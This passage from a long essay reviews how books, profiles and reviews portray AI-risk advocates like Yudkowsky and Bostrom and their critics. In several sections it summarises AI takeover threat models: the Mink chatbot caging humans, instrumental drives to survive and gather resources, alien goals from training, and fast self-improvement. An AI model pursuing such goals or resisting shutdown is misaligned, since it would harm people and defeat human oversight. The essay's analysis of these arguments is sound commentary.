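The arithmetic shows why this bothers him. A project with a 10^-40 chance of securing those 10^52 lives saves a trillion lives in expectation, so it beats saving a billion people for certain. If the chance is really 10^-46, the project saves only a million in expectation, which is far worse than saving the billion. Nobody has evidence that could tell these two probabilities apart, but the decision depends on which is correct. Karpf says more bluntly that the probabilities are "completely made up".

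Becker also draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that the future is likely to contain so many people. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century. Humanity would then survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of the risk from this century, but none from later ones, would raise the average to six. The gain would be one century at any constant level of risk, because people who get through the safe century face the same odds as before. For there to be 10^52 people, the risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there for an extremely long time. Many longtermists hope that an aligned superintelligence would bring this about, but Thorstad sees no good evidence that it would.

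This is a strong argument against relying on 10^52 future people and a weak one against worrying about AI. 

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan answers Émile Torres with a point that also applies to Becker. Like the reader who corrected Chivers on Pascal's mugging, Brennan notes that hardly anyone who works on AI risk thinks the chance is tiny, and concludes that the dispute is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction in 30 years.

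Becker cares about future people too. He told Hendrix that climate change is "an existential threat to human civilization", and he complains in the book that Ord and MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" in playing it down. But he supports his claim about the mainstream with a few named researchers and cites no survey of climate scientists. In the same chapter he cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to criticize surveys of AI researchers for vague terms and unrepresentative samples. By that standard, a few climate researchers are even weaker evidence of what their field thinks.

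### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres made a broader version of the case in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, which asked why so many organizations want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Anuja Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they looked for an answer by reading the movement's leading figures, using investigative reporting on who funds whom, and studying the history of eugenics.

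Their answer is a bundle of seven ideologies. Transhumanists want to remake human beings with technology. Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and 1990s. Singularitarians expect a sudden break in history, perhaps when AI starts improving itself, and cosmists want humans to merge with machines and spread through the universe. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

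Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies belong together because they share ancestors, members, hopes and prejudices. Torres had laid out much of the history in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the Extropian movement, and in the 1990s Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list, for which he later apologized in part. Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, worked for Yudkowsky's institute and popularized the term AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the eugenicists' attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

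The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a system with a definite job, such as reading X-rays, because they know what counts as doing the job well. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can design tests to show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with limited, well-defined uses. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, since he doesn't want anyone to build a superintelligence either.

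Becker seems to have taken less from the paper than the resemblance suggests. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres says Becker came up with his own name for the worldview, the "ideology of technological salvation", before he had come across their work. He describes its promise as "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest." Karpf recommends the book as a way to introduce people to TESCREAL without exhausting them first. (His list of the ideologies adds effective accelerationism, which isn't one of the seven.)

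Brennan's main objection is that the label confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. They can argue because they agree on some unusual things, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats share many assumptions, such as that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Telling the peasant about liberal democracy would be useful, but it wouldn't explain who wants to cut taxes. Also, many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

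Torres replies that they never said everyone in the bundle was identical, and calls the quarrels inside it "the narcissism of small differences". Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist known online as Beff Jezos. Both men want superintelligence eventually and would accept posthuman successors. Yudkowsky once said on a podcast that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. This is good evidence that his hopes are stranger than newspaper readers might guess. Torres thinks the one significant difference between the men is that Yudkowsky wants the AI to adopt human values, and therefore wants a pause until people know how to make that happen.

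For everyone else, though, the difference that matters is that Verdon wants companies to go ahead now while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop them, so a legislator who treated the two as allies would misunderstand both.

It is also hard to say who counts as a TESCREAList, because Torres's definition varies. The Truthdig article defines one in one place as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and in another as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", which could include a LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities. In the later article, Torres requires a belief that people ought to create posthumans. Torres also writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while one commenter guessed 5 to 10% of adults there. Neither cites a survey. The thesis is much more reliable as a history of where the AI companies' ideas came from than as a guide to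 what any particular person now wants.

### Karen Hao's empires

Karen Hao, a journalist with an engineering degree from MIT, criticizes the advocates by criticizing the companies. Her *Empire of AI* (2025) is mostly a history of OpenAI. In a passage reproduced by the Whiting Foundation, she compares the big AI companies to colonial empires, which seized resources, exploited labor and justified both with talk of progress and of rival empires. According to Australian Book Review, she alternates between OpenAI's inner circle and countries such as Kenya, Venezuela, Uruguay and Chile, where people do much of the hardest work of building AI models.

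Hao presents AI safety advocates as one side of a feud. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, she describes "boomers", who think AGI will bring utopia, and "doomers", who think it will destroy humanity. She says their clashes help explain why OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and then took him back. But she thinks both factions believe AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must be the ones to control it.

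A careful person who fears AGI may decide to build it first if they believe it is coming whatever anyone does and most of the people building it are careless. Doing so takes money and speed, and it gives every rival another competitor to beat. Farrell tells a similar story about OpenAI, whose founders did not trust commercial companies to get AI right, and about Anthropic, which people from OpenAI set up to take the risk more seriously. Big Think, introducing an interview with Hao, says that OpenAI's altruistic mission has worked as a marketing ploy even if the fear behind it was genuine.

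This is a better criticism than the charge that the doomers are pretending, because it holds even if they are sincere. It applies to advocates who founded or joined AI companies, but not to MIRI, which wants nobody to control a superintelligence because it thinks nobody could.

Hao has had to correct the book's claim that a data center Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population of Cerrillos, about 88,000 people. Andy Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* questioned the number. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that labeled residents' water use in liters when the figures were in cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. With the right units, residents used about 5.10 billion liters a year and the data center could use about 5.33 billion, or 1.045 times as much.

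Masley puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao's figure assumes that the data center would draw the maximum Google requested, 169 liters per second, year-round. Critics wanted her to discount that amount, but she replied that there is no agreed discount and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Her wording, "could use", is defensible, but readers may mistake the maximum for a forecast. She also changed a sentence about AI's worldwide water demand. It now says that AI could "use", rather than "consume", 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, and that the water is mostly, not entirely, fresh.

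The corrections weaken one of Hao's most striking examples of environmental harm but do not affect her account of the boomers and doomers. Masley runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C. (WIRED, 2025), so a reader of Hao or Becker might have suspected his motives, but Hao checked his arithmetic and thanked him.

### Does describing people refute them?

Karpf admires Becker for taking "patently unserious ideas seriously" and then refuting them. He thinks the ideas deserve attention only because powerful people believe them. That is a good reason to write the book, but a reviewer who is already sure the ideas are silly is unlikely to notice if one of the refutations fails.

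Farrell offers a better defense. He says Becker's book "is not about AI as a working technology" but about the idea of AI, and compares its believers to the alchemists who won the support of the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II. He doesn't think the believers are stupid, and he allows that their visions may have helped produce real breakthroughs. If the question is why rich and clever people talk about living forever, describing them is the right way to answer it. But the alchemists couldn't turn mercury into gold because of facts about mercury. Their wish to be rich and immortal explains why they kept trying, and would have explained it equally well if the method had worked.

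Becker is at his best when he has facts of this kind. Wendy Grossman, in *Review: More Everything Forever*, recalls someone telling her that "If it violates physics, you can ignore it," and praises Becker for using his knowledge of physics to debunk claims. Mars is too far away and too poisonous for people to settle any time soon. But superintelligence doesn't violate any known law of physics, and there Becker relies more on history and character. He told Hendrix that he doesn't think general intelligence "is a thing" and said the concept has a long and racist history. Even if he is right about that history, we can't infer from it whether a machine could out-plan a human.

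Wood accuses him of dismissing Bostrom's views on AI because of what Bostrom has said about race, and Elon Musk's because Musk is naive about Mars. When the only evidence for a claim is a person's judgment, it's fair to ask how good their other judgments have been and what they stand to gain. Ord's one in six is such a claim, and so is any p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The paperclip argument is different because readers can check each step themselves, whoever proposed it.

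Wood falls into the habit himself. He noticed that the book averaged 4.29 stars out of 5 on Goodreads and attributed this to readers' hunger to scorn the very rich.

### The doubts about AI, as of late 2026

Becker turned in his final edits a few days before the American election of November 2024, and his technical examples are now dated. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* includes one of them. Becker asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China was the only artificial structure visible from Spain, and it answered that others were visible too, such as the Eiffel Tower and skyscrapers in Dubai. He argued that such errors would continue until an AI understood how words relate to the things they stand for. He also argued that training on more internet text, much of it now written by chatbots, could make some models break down and produce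 nonsense.

He was right that the errors would continue. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Google researchers, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions of the questions. But the models did not collapse, and they showed extraordinary ability on hard questions despite being unreliable on easy ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. A reader who concluded from the Spanish example that chatbots would never do serious intellectual work would have been badly misled.

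The evidence on AI improving AI is more mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. But for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. So AI is already speeding up AI research, as the theory of an intelligence explosion requires, but there is no sign yet that it can do the research without people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, sees "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. That now looks easier to defend than Becker's flat statement to Hendrix that AGI "is not coming in the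 way that they think it is".

Hao's doubts about AGI have a similar problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she cited a survey in which roughly 75% of long-standing AI researchers not paid by industry did not think the field was on the path to AGI. She then called AGI "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon". Even in 2025, the survey didn't support that conclusion, since about a quarter of the researchers hadn't ruled the path out.

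Becker's political argument has held up better. He told Hendrix that even a superintelligence couldn't fix the climate, because the obstacle is persuading people to act, not a lack of technology. He said it could succeed only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that", an outcome Yudkowsky would also oppose.

### Becker and Chivers

Oddly, Yudkowsky refused Chivers an interview but talked to Becker, the hostile author. Chivers depended on rationalists to vouch for him and spent time at their meetings, so he could show how they behave with each other. Becker didn't need to stay on good terms with anyone, and he asked more outsiders what they thought of the ideas.

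Chivers starts with the argument about AI, while Becker starts with the robot servants Yudkowsky imagines. Becker's readers therefore learn about the hoped-for paradise before they have any reason to fear AI, and the fear then looks like part of the same fantasy. But someone can accept the argument that AI is dangerous and have no interest in living forever, as with Chivers, who worries about his children.

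Chivers can't quite dismiss Yudkowsky's argument, and treats him mainly as its source. Becker is more interested in what Yudkowsky's dreams reveal about him. In a passage from *More Everything Forever* quoted on Goodreads, he examines Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction, whose hero has goals "suspiciously similar" to the author's own, including an end to death. The hero prefers to call world domination "world optimisation". The passage is funny and probably perceptive. Becker can also be kind, and Karpf praises his account of how the early death of Kurzweil's father led Kurzweil to a philosophy of defeating death.

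Chivers left out most of the dispute over whether rival AIs could keep a dangerous one in check, and he wrote too early to cover the race that followed ChatGPT. Becker writes a great deal about billionaires but little about the bed nets and cash transfers that effective altruists pay for, or the large share of their incomes that Ord and MacAskill give away. Wood complains that Becker also neglects AI safety researchers, who are harder to ridicule than a man with a cryonics medallion. These researchers include the international team of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field.

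## How have profiles and reviews portrayed Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their critics?

Chivers and Becker wrote whole books, so they had room for both the argument and the people who make it. A magazine profile is shorter and has to describe a person, so details such as the subject's childhood and clothes leave less space for the argument. Many reviewers of Yudkowsky's latest book also wrote about him, though a book review doesn't have to discuss the author.

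### Bostrom in 2015

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled Bostrom for The New Yorker after his book *Superintelligence* became an unlikely bestseller. Khatchadourian opens with the book's claim that humanity could engineer its own extinction, and explains the intelligence explosion. He then quotes people who think this is nonsense. Oren Etzioni calls the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and the technologist Jaron Lanier says the dispute "is really about religion". Khatchadourian moves to Oxford only after quoting these critics. There, Bostrom opens a door with his elbow, avoids handshakes, and drinks a purple-green vegetable smoothie for lunch because it saves time.

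Khatchadourian usually connects the oddities to the ideas. Near the end, before Bostrom gives a talk at the Royal Society, Khatchadourian notices a leather band around his ankle with contact details for a cryonics company. By then, readers know that Bostrom came to AI through transhumanism and hopes that technology will abolish death. The band helps explain why a man who fears superintelligence also tells the audience that it would be tragic never to develop machine intelligence fully. Becker describes a similar object, Sandberg's medallion, but it mostly makes its owner look strange.

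In his profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian finds parts of *Superintelligence* so speculative that they are hard to take seriously. He suspects that Bostrom gives his imagined machines nearly divine powers partly out of transhumanist longing.

Khatchadourian also checked the skeptics' predictions, which journalists do much less often. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, said that describing an image was among the hardest tasks for a machine and would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a system that produced captions like "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Khatchadourian went back to Poggio, who said the system did not understand what it saw. Poggio then added that human intelligence might be the same kind of thing, in which case he was wrong.

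Etzioni told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would expect "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. Ten years later, according to Collier, 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Etzioni could say he meant something closer to a human mind, but the word "remotely" makes that difficult to argue.

Khatchadourian also shows researchers changing their minds. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gathered AI scientists at Asilomar in California to discuss long-term risks, most doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. One organizer summed up the mood as "it's all academic". After advances in deep learning, a similar group met in Puerto Rico in 2015, and many prominent researchers signed a letter asking for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Some of the researchers were responding to experiments, which undercuts Lanier's claim that the dispute was only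 about faith, though it isn't evidence that Bostrom was right.

At the Royal Society, Geoffrey Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought governments would use it to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He also told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton already held much of this view in 2015, though newspapers treated his warnings eight years later as a sudden conversion. He had mainly changed his mind about how soon the danger would come.

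Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom refers to Yudkowsky, without naming him, as the "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute. As an Oxford philosopher, Bostrom was easier for a serious magazine to accept. Khatchadourian credits him with bringing philosophical order to ideas from a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem", and Bostrom complains that cranks have traditionally occupied the subject.

### Bostrom after the email

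The Extropians' mailing list was part of that ecosystem. Khatchadourian calls its discussions "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking", and Sandberg compares them to the debates of the early Surrealists. Neither mentions the racist email that Bostrom sent to the list in the 1990s, in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after hearing that people were searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email but declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, because it was not his field. Vice's headline described him as a prominent AI philosopher and the "father" of longtermism. When Oxford closed his institute the following year, the Observer's headline on its legacy began with "Eugenics on steroids", a phrase from Émile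 Torres.

Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile treated transhumanism mainly as the way a clever young Bostrom became interested in superintelligence. After 2023, reporters focused on the transhumanism itself. They had good reason, since Bostrom writes about improving human minds and about which futures are worth having, and the email raises the question of whose minds he meant. A profile that left this out today would be badly incomplete. But readers who want to know whether a superintelligence would let people switch it off will learn more from Khatchadourian's profile, which Bostrom's website still links to and labels "old".

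### Roose on the "prophet of doom"

Journalists have called both Bostrom and Yudkowsky prophets. In his 2013 feature for Aeon, Andersen described Bostrom as "a doomsday prophet for the empirical set". The New York Times called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom" in the headline of a September 2025 profile by Kevin Roose, then the paper's technology columnist. An Indian newspaper reprinted the profile with light edits as *DoomsdAI*.

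Roose starts with his first meeting with Yudkowsky, who told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. He compares Yudkowsky to a doomsday preacher but then explains why he matters. Yudkowsky helped start two of the companies that he now wants governments to stop. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor.

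Roose gives the argument a few short paragraphs. He explains the orthogonality thesis well enough, saying that a system would not automatically get kinder as it got smarter. On instrumental convergence, he says only that an AI with a goal could adopt strategies that end up harming humans, and then gives the paperclip example. He leaves out the general reason, which is that surviving and gathering resources help with nearly any goal. A reader could repeat the paperclip story but might struggle to say why it should apply to an AI that made something else.

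Roose does put objections to Yudkowsky, with mixed results. He asks whether researchers' progress in studying the inner workings of AI models has reduced the danger. Yudkowsky replies that nobody asks a physicist whether recent discoveries have changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The reply is memorable but weak, because it treats his theory as if it were as well established as gravity, which his critics dispute. Roose does not press him on it in print.

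Yudkowsky answers better when Roose asks about AI's current harms. He says that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, should not have spent all his time on the young women poisoned by radium paint in the 1920s. The comparison acknowledges the present harm and works if the future danger is real, but it doesn't help readers judge whether Yudkowsky is right about that danger, as Szilard was.

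Much of the last part is about how Yudkowsky presents himself. He has trimmed his beard, replaced a golden top hat with a newsboy cap, and taken an erotic fantasy novel off Amazon after a fan worried that it would put readers off. He at first resisted a profile because he thinks rational people should care about ideas instead of personalities, but he seems to have concluded that they, or at least people who buy books, don't.

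Roose then gives his own p(doom), between 5% and 10%, which he says makes him "a tame moderate by comparison". It is useful for a reporter to disclose this, and odd that a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe now counts as tame. But his reasons are thin. He doesn't explain why he says alignment isn't a lost cause, and he points out that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots with no clear signs of impending doom. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that nobody had built yet, so their experience is weak evidence about whether he is right.

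### Roose's book and the story of the feud

Roose has since left the Times, and his website lists him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic. *The AGI Chronicles* (Roose, 2026) covers the race to build AGI from 2015 onward. Its publisher says the story is told by the people who are building AGI "or trying to stop it from coming into existence", which makes Yudkowsky's side part of a much larger cast. In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, a review for The New Republic, Bacharach (2026) found so many recurring characters that he had ChatGPT list them.

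Broadcasters presented Roose's book mainly as a story about executives. The public radio program Here & Now titled its segment *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026). NPR introduced its own segment, *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), by describing billionaires who have been fighting over the danger for a decade or more. (Roose also hosts a podcast that he makes in partnership with NPR.) Lanier had used religious language to dismiss people who warned about AI, but NPR used it to describe the pursuit of AGI, and Bacharach calls the industry's executives "by turns messianic and apocalyptic".

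A feud is easy to follow because a listener can enjoy it without deciding who is right. Framing the story as a feud helps explain why people left one company to found another, as Hao also does, but it does little to show whether any of them can control what they are building.

An early and very favorable review in Kirkus Reviews (2026) calls Roose's book "the best single explainer" of how AI came about, though it wrongly expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence". The review does not mention Yudkowsky. The danger it describes most clearly is that AI could cause death and destruction "in the wrong hands", whereas Yudkowsky thinks AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Roose seems more worried than he was a year earlier, since the reviewer quotes his concern "that we are running out of time to align them with our values".

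### One book, several reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a good comparison, because the reviewers all read the same 233 pages.

The book broadly argues that AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence and may succeed. They grow such a system by training rather than writing it line by line, and the goals it ends up with match the intended ones only loosely. Evolution, for instance, shaped people to spread their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sweetness and then invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence with equally unexpected goals would value other uses of the world more than keeping people in it. Engineers could not learn from failures as they usually do, because the first serious one would kill everyone. It concludes that governments should ban further progress, monitor anyone who has more than eight of the best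 chips of 2024, and, if necessary, bomb data centers that break the rules.

Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger who helped Chivers, gave one of the fullest accounts of this. Alexander (2025) retells Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages humans and forces them to chat. In a slightly more complex one, it prefers artificial chat partners, as some people prefer cartoon characters to real lovers, and so has no use for humans. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Soares explain this step remarkably well, but he wonders whether it is the step most people doubt.

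Alexander's own doubts are about speed. In the book's disaster story, a company discovers a technique that lets its AI become much smarter when it runs on more chips at once, and the AI goes from safe to dangerous almost immediately. Alexander objects that the authors have invented a technology that happens to justify their disagreement with more moderate people. He says that if they think such a jump is likely, they should have argued for it, because it is what most divides them from the rest of the field. He still recommends the book to ordinary readers.

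Collier disputes the same step but is much harsher. She complains that the book spends whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want, but only two sentences of its introduction on why AI should improve so suddenly. She also notes that, although the book now claims developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, Yudkowsky reached the same frightening conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft an AI by hand. He thought then that its goals would change during rapid self-improvement.

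Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that both routes lead to alien goals, since two independent arguments can support the same conclusion. But if the conclusion stays the same after almost everything about the technology has changed, readers can fairly ask what would count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, make this complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as their target because they could find no single text that unites the AI safety community. That is understandable, but a rebuttal of Yudkowsky does not answer the many researchers who think he is too certain.

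A 2025 review in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, challenges a later step in the argument. The reviewer grants that a superintelligence might have strange goals but sees no convincing reason why it would exterminate people. The reviewer argues that humans keep monkeys around, even if getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader replied in the comments that more than half of primate species are in danger because people value timber and farmland more than monkeys. This is a good argument for expecting a catastrophe, but it doesn't quite show that *everyone* dies.

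The reviewer still thinks the prose is the bigger problem, calling it "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and full of tortured sentences. Another commenter asked whether the reviewer disagreed with any of the arguments.

In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, and lists this alongside other failed predictions, such as Malthus's on population. But he adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. Shariatmadari suggests that Yudkowsky's figure of over 99% might reflect either monomania or unusually thorough thought. The survey can't really settle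 this, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject, and 9% is still far below 99%.

These four reviewers differ less over whether to worry than over which part of the book let them down:

| Reviewer | Is the argument stated? | What the reviewer disputes | Space for the authors' manner | Worried about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Yes, at length | The sudden jump to superintelligence | Some, mostly affectionate | Yes, with a p(doom) below 25% |
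| Collier | Yes | The sudden jump, and so the single chance to get it right | Some, on their condescension and fixed views | Yes |
| Transformer | Yes, briefly | The move from strange goals to extermination | A great deal, on the prose | Yes |
| Shariatmadari | Yes | The authors' confidence, given past predictions | Some, on Yudkowsky's record | Takes it seriously |

Becker, who doubts that general intelligence exists, reviewed the book for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf calls the review "scathing" and "wonderfully pointed", and introduces a conversation in which he and Becker discuss everything that annoyed them about the book.

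### Harsh reviews from people who agree

Collier and Transformer's reviewer, who both think advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote two of the harshest reviews. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reviewer had been "really excited" about the book but did not find the clear explanation they expected of why experts worry.

Allies were understandably hard on the book. They already knew the argument and compared this version with better ones, and they had more to lose if a bad version became the famous one. Transformer's reviewer wanted a book that would persuade governments to act, and agrees with its authors that companies must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe. The reviewer also admits that some critics found the book "extremely readable", so insiders may have been wrong about what would bore other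 readers.

A better reason, from Collier, is that small differences in the argument lead to very different policies. If AI improves gradually, a ban on research would stop researchers from learning from each generation. If one system leaps past all the others overnight, such research is close to useless and a ban is the obvious course. People can therefore agree that AI might kill everyone and still think each other's plans are disastrous.

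A journalist would be badly wrong to treat bad reviews of the book as a verdict on AI safety, because critics can be hostile to Yudkowsky without being hostile to engineers who want AI systems to be reliable. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, rejects predictions of doom, but one theme of his essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) is "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

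The reviews don't seem to have hurt sales much. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and, according to its publisher's page on Apple Books, The New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the best books of 2025. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) listed admirers including Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and reported that a congressman had held up a copy in Congress. A reporter who treated AI risk as a left-wing or right-wing issue would have trouble explaining such an unusual mix of admirers.

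### What the authors' lives are for

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that when a book claims everyone will die, "the only question that matters" for reviewers is whether the claim is correct. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* instead finds the book's content less interesting than what Yudkowsky and Soares leave out. It argues that they don't really care whether the human species survives, because they would welcome the right kind of superintelligence and posthuman successors.

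A reviewer for Arc noticed the same omission but drew a milder conclusion. The reviewer writes that the authors play down their transhumanism because they are trying to build a broad coalition against AI. The reviewer strongly disagrees with transhumanism but advises against dismissing the book. That advice seems right. Voters considering joining the coalition should know what its leaders hope for later, but someone who wants humans to stay as they are has at least as much reason to stop a dangerous AI as someone who wants to upload their mind.

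Many writers mention Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which makes it an especially good example of how they use biography. New Statesman (2025) gives its length as 661,619 words, then moves on to his 1.8-million-word "BDSM decision theory D&D fic". Roose also mentions both works, but adds that employees of top AI companies tell him, a little sheepishly, that the Harry Potter story inspired their careers. Alexander once thought the project was a waste of Yudkowsky's time, but now jokes that it brought AI safety a few billion dollars' worth of free labor from talented students.

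The Spectator's reviewer names two other readers of the story before discussing the book's argument: Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the center of Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business, and Ziz, whose followers prosecutors have linked to several killings. Alexander estimates that the story has had hundreds of thousands of readers, so these two would be at most about one in 100,000. Any popular novel could probably have as high a share of notorious readers. Roose's detail is more informative because it helps explain how a man without a degree came to influence an industry.

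Still, biography can matter when people ask for trust. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, makes a running religious joke in his section titles, which include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". But he says he goes over the community's history because its alumni now want the public to trust them on AI. How they have treated each other and handled money is relevant if they want to inspect AI companies or advise governments, but much less relevant to an argument that anyone can read and check.

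### The critics

Writers looking for a critic of Yudkowsky or Bostrom often turn to Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun or Émile Torres, who disagree with one another. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks fears of extinction are absurd and wants to build more capable machines. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the industry overrates its current methods, but he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Gebru and Bender criticized that letter for dwelling on imaginary future dangers. Torres wants to stop the race to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky does, but considers Yudkowsky's philosophy part of the danger.

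News stories about Gebru have mostly covered her departure from Google in 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google said she resigned. This made her part of a story about corporate power, where the obvious question is who treated whom badly. She had strong evidence of her own on bias in AI. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs that identify gender from faces misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Her later claim that ideologies with roots in eugenics drive the race to AGI needs a different kind of evidence, and reporters can't treat her authority on bias as support for it.

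In 2023, New York magazine published *You Are Not a Parrot*, Elizabeth Weil's long and admiring profile of Bender, a linguist. Weil retells a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller about two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts impersonating one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from the form of text alone.

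Weil included Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who disagrees with Bender about how words get their meaning. But readers in 2023 could also have put the question about the bear and the sticks to ChatGPT, which had learned mostly from text and could give sensible advice. Bender can answer that giving useful advice isn't the same as understanding. If so, the octopus thought experiment no longer shows what such a system will be unable to do, and so can't settle how dangerous it could be.

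LeCun has made predictions that are easier to check. In a 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained only on text, not even a distant successor to GPT-3, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. In 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that worries about AI's threat to humanity were "complete B.S." and that current systems were less intelligent than a cat. Cats are better at physical tasks, but AI systems can write software, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

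It is reasonable to hold Yudkowsky to a higher standard than his critics, since he wants governments to ban a technology and, as a last resort, to bomb data centers. But someone who says a machine will never do something is also making a forecast. Writers who mention Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology should treat LeCun's prediction about the table the same way, as Khatchadourian did with Poggio's. They should also mention interests on both sides. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave both interviews, and Mechanize's founders would have to close their company if they lost their argument with Yudkowsky.

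Marcus's case shows why it helps to quote a forecast exactly. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Someone who read only the headline would not have expected the progress of the next four years. But Marcus also argued in the essay that making networks bigger would not by itself make them reliable, and the best models still don't answer easy questions correctly every time.

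## Why did the New York Times and the rationalists fall out?

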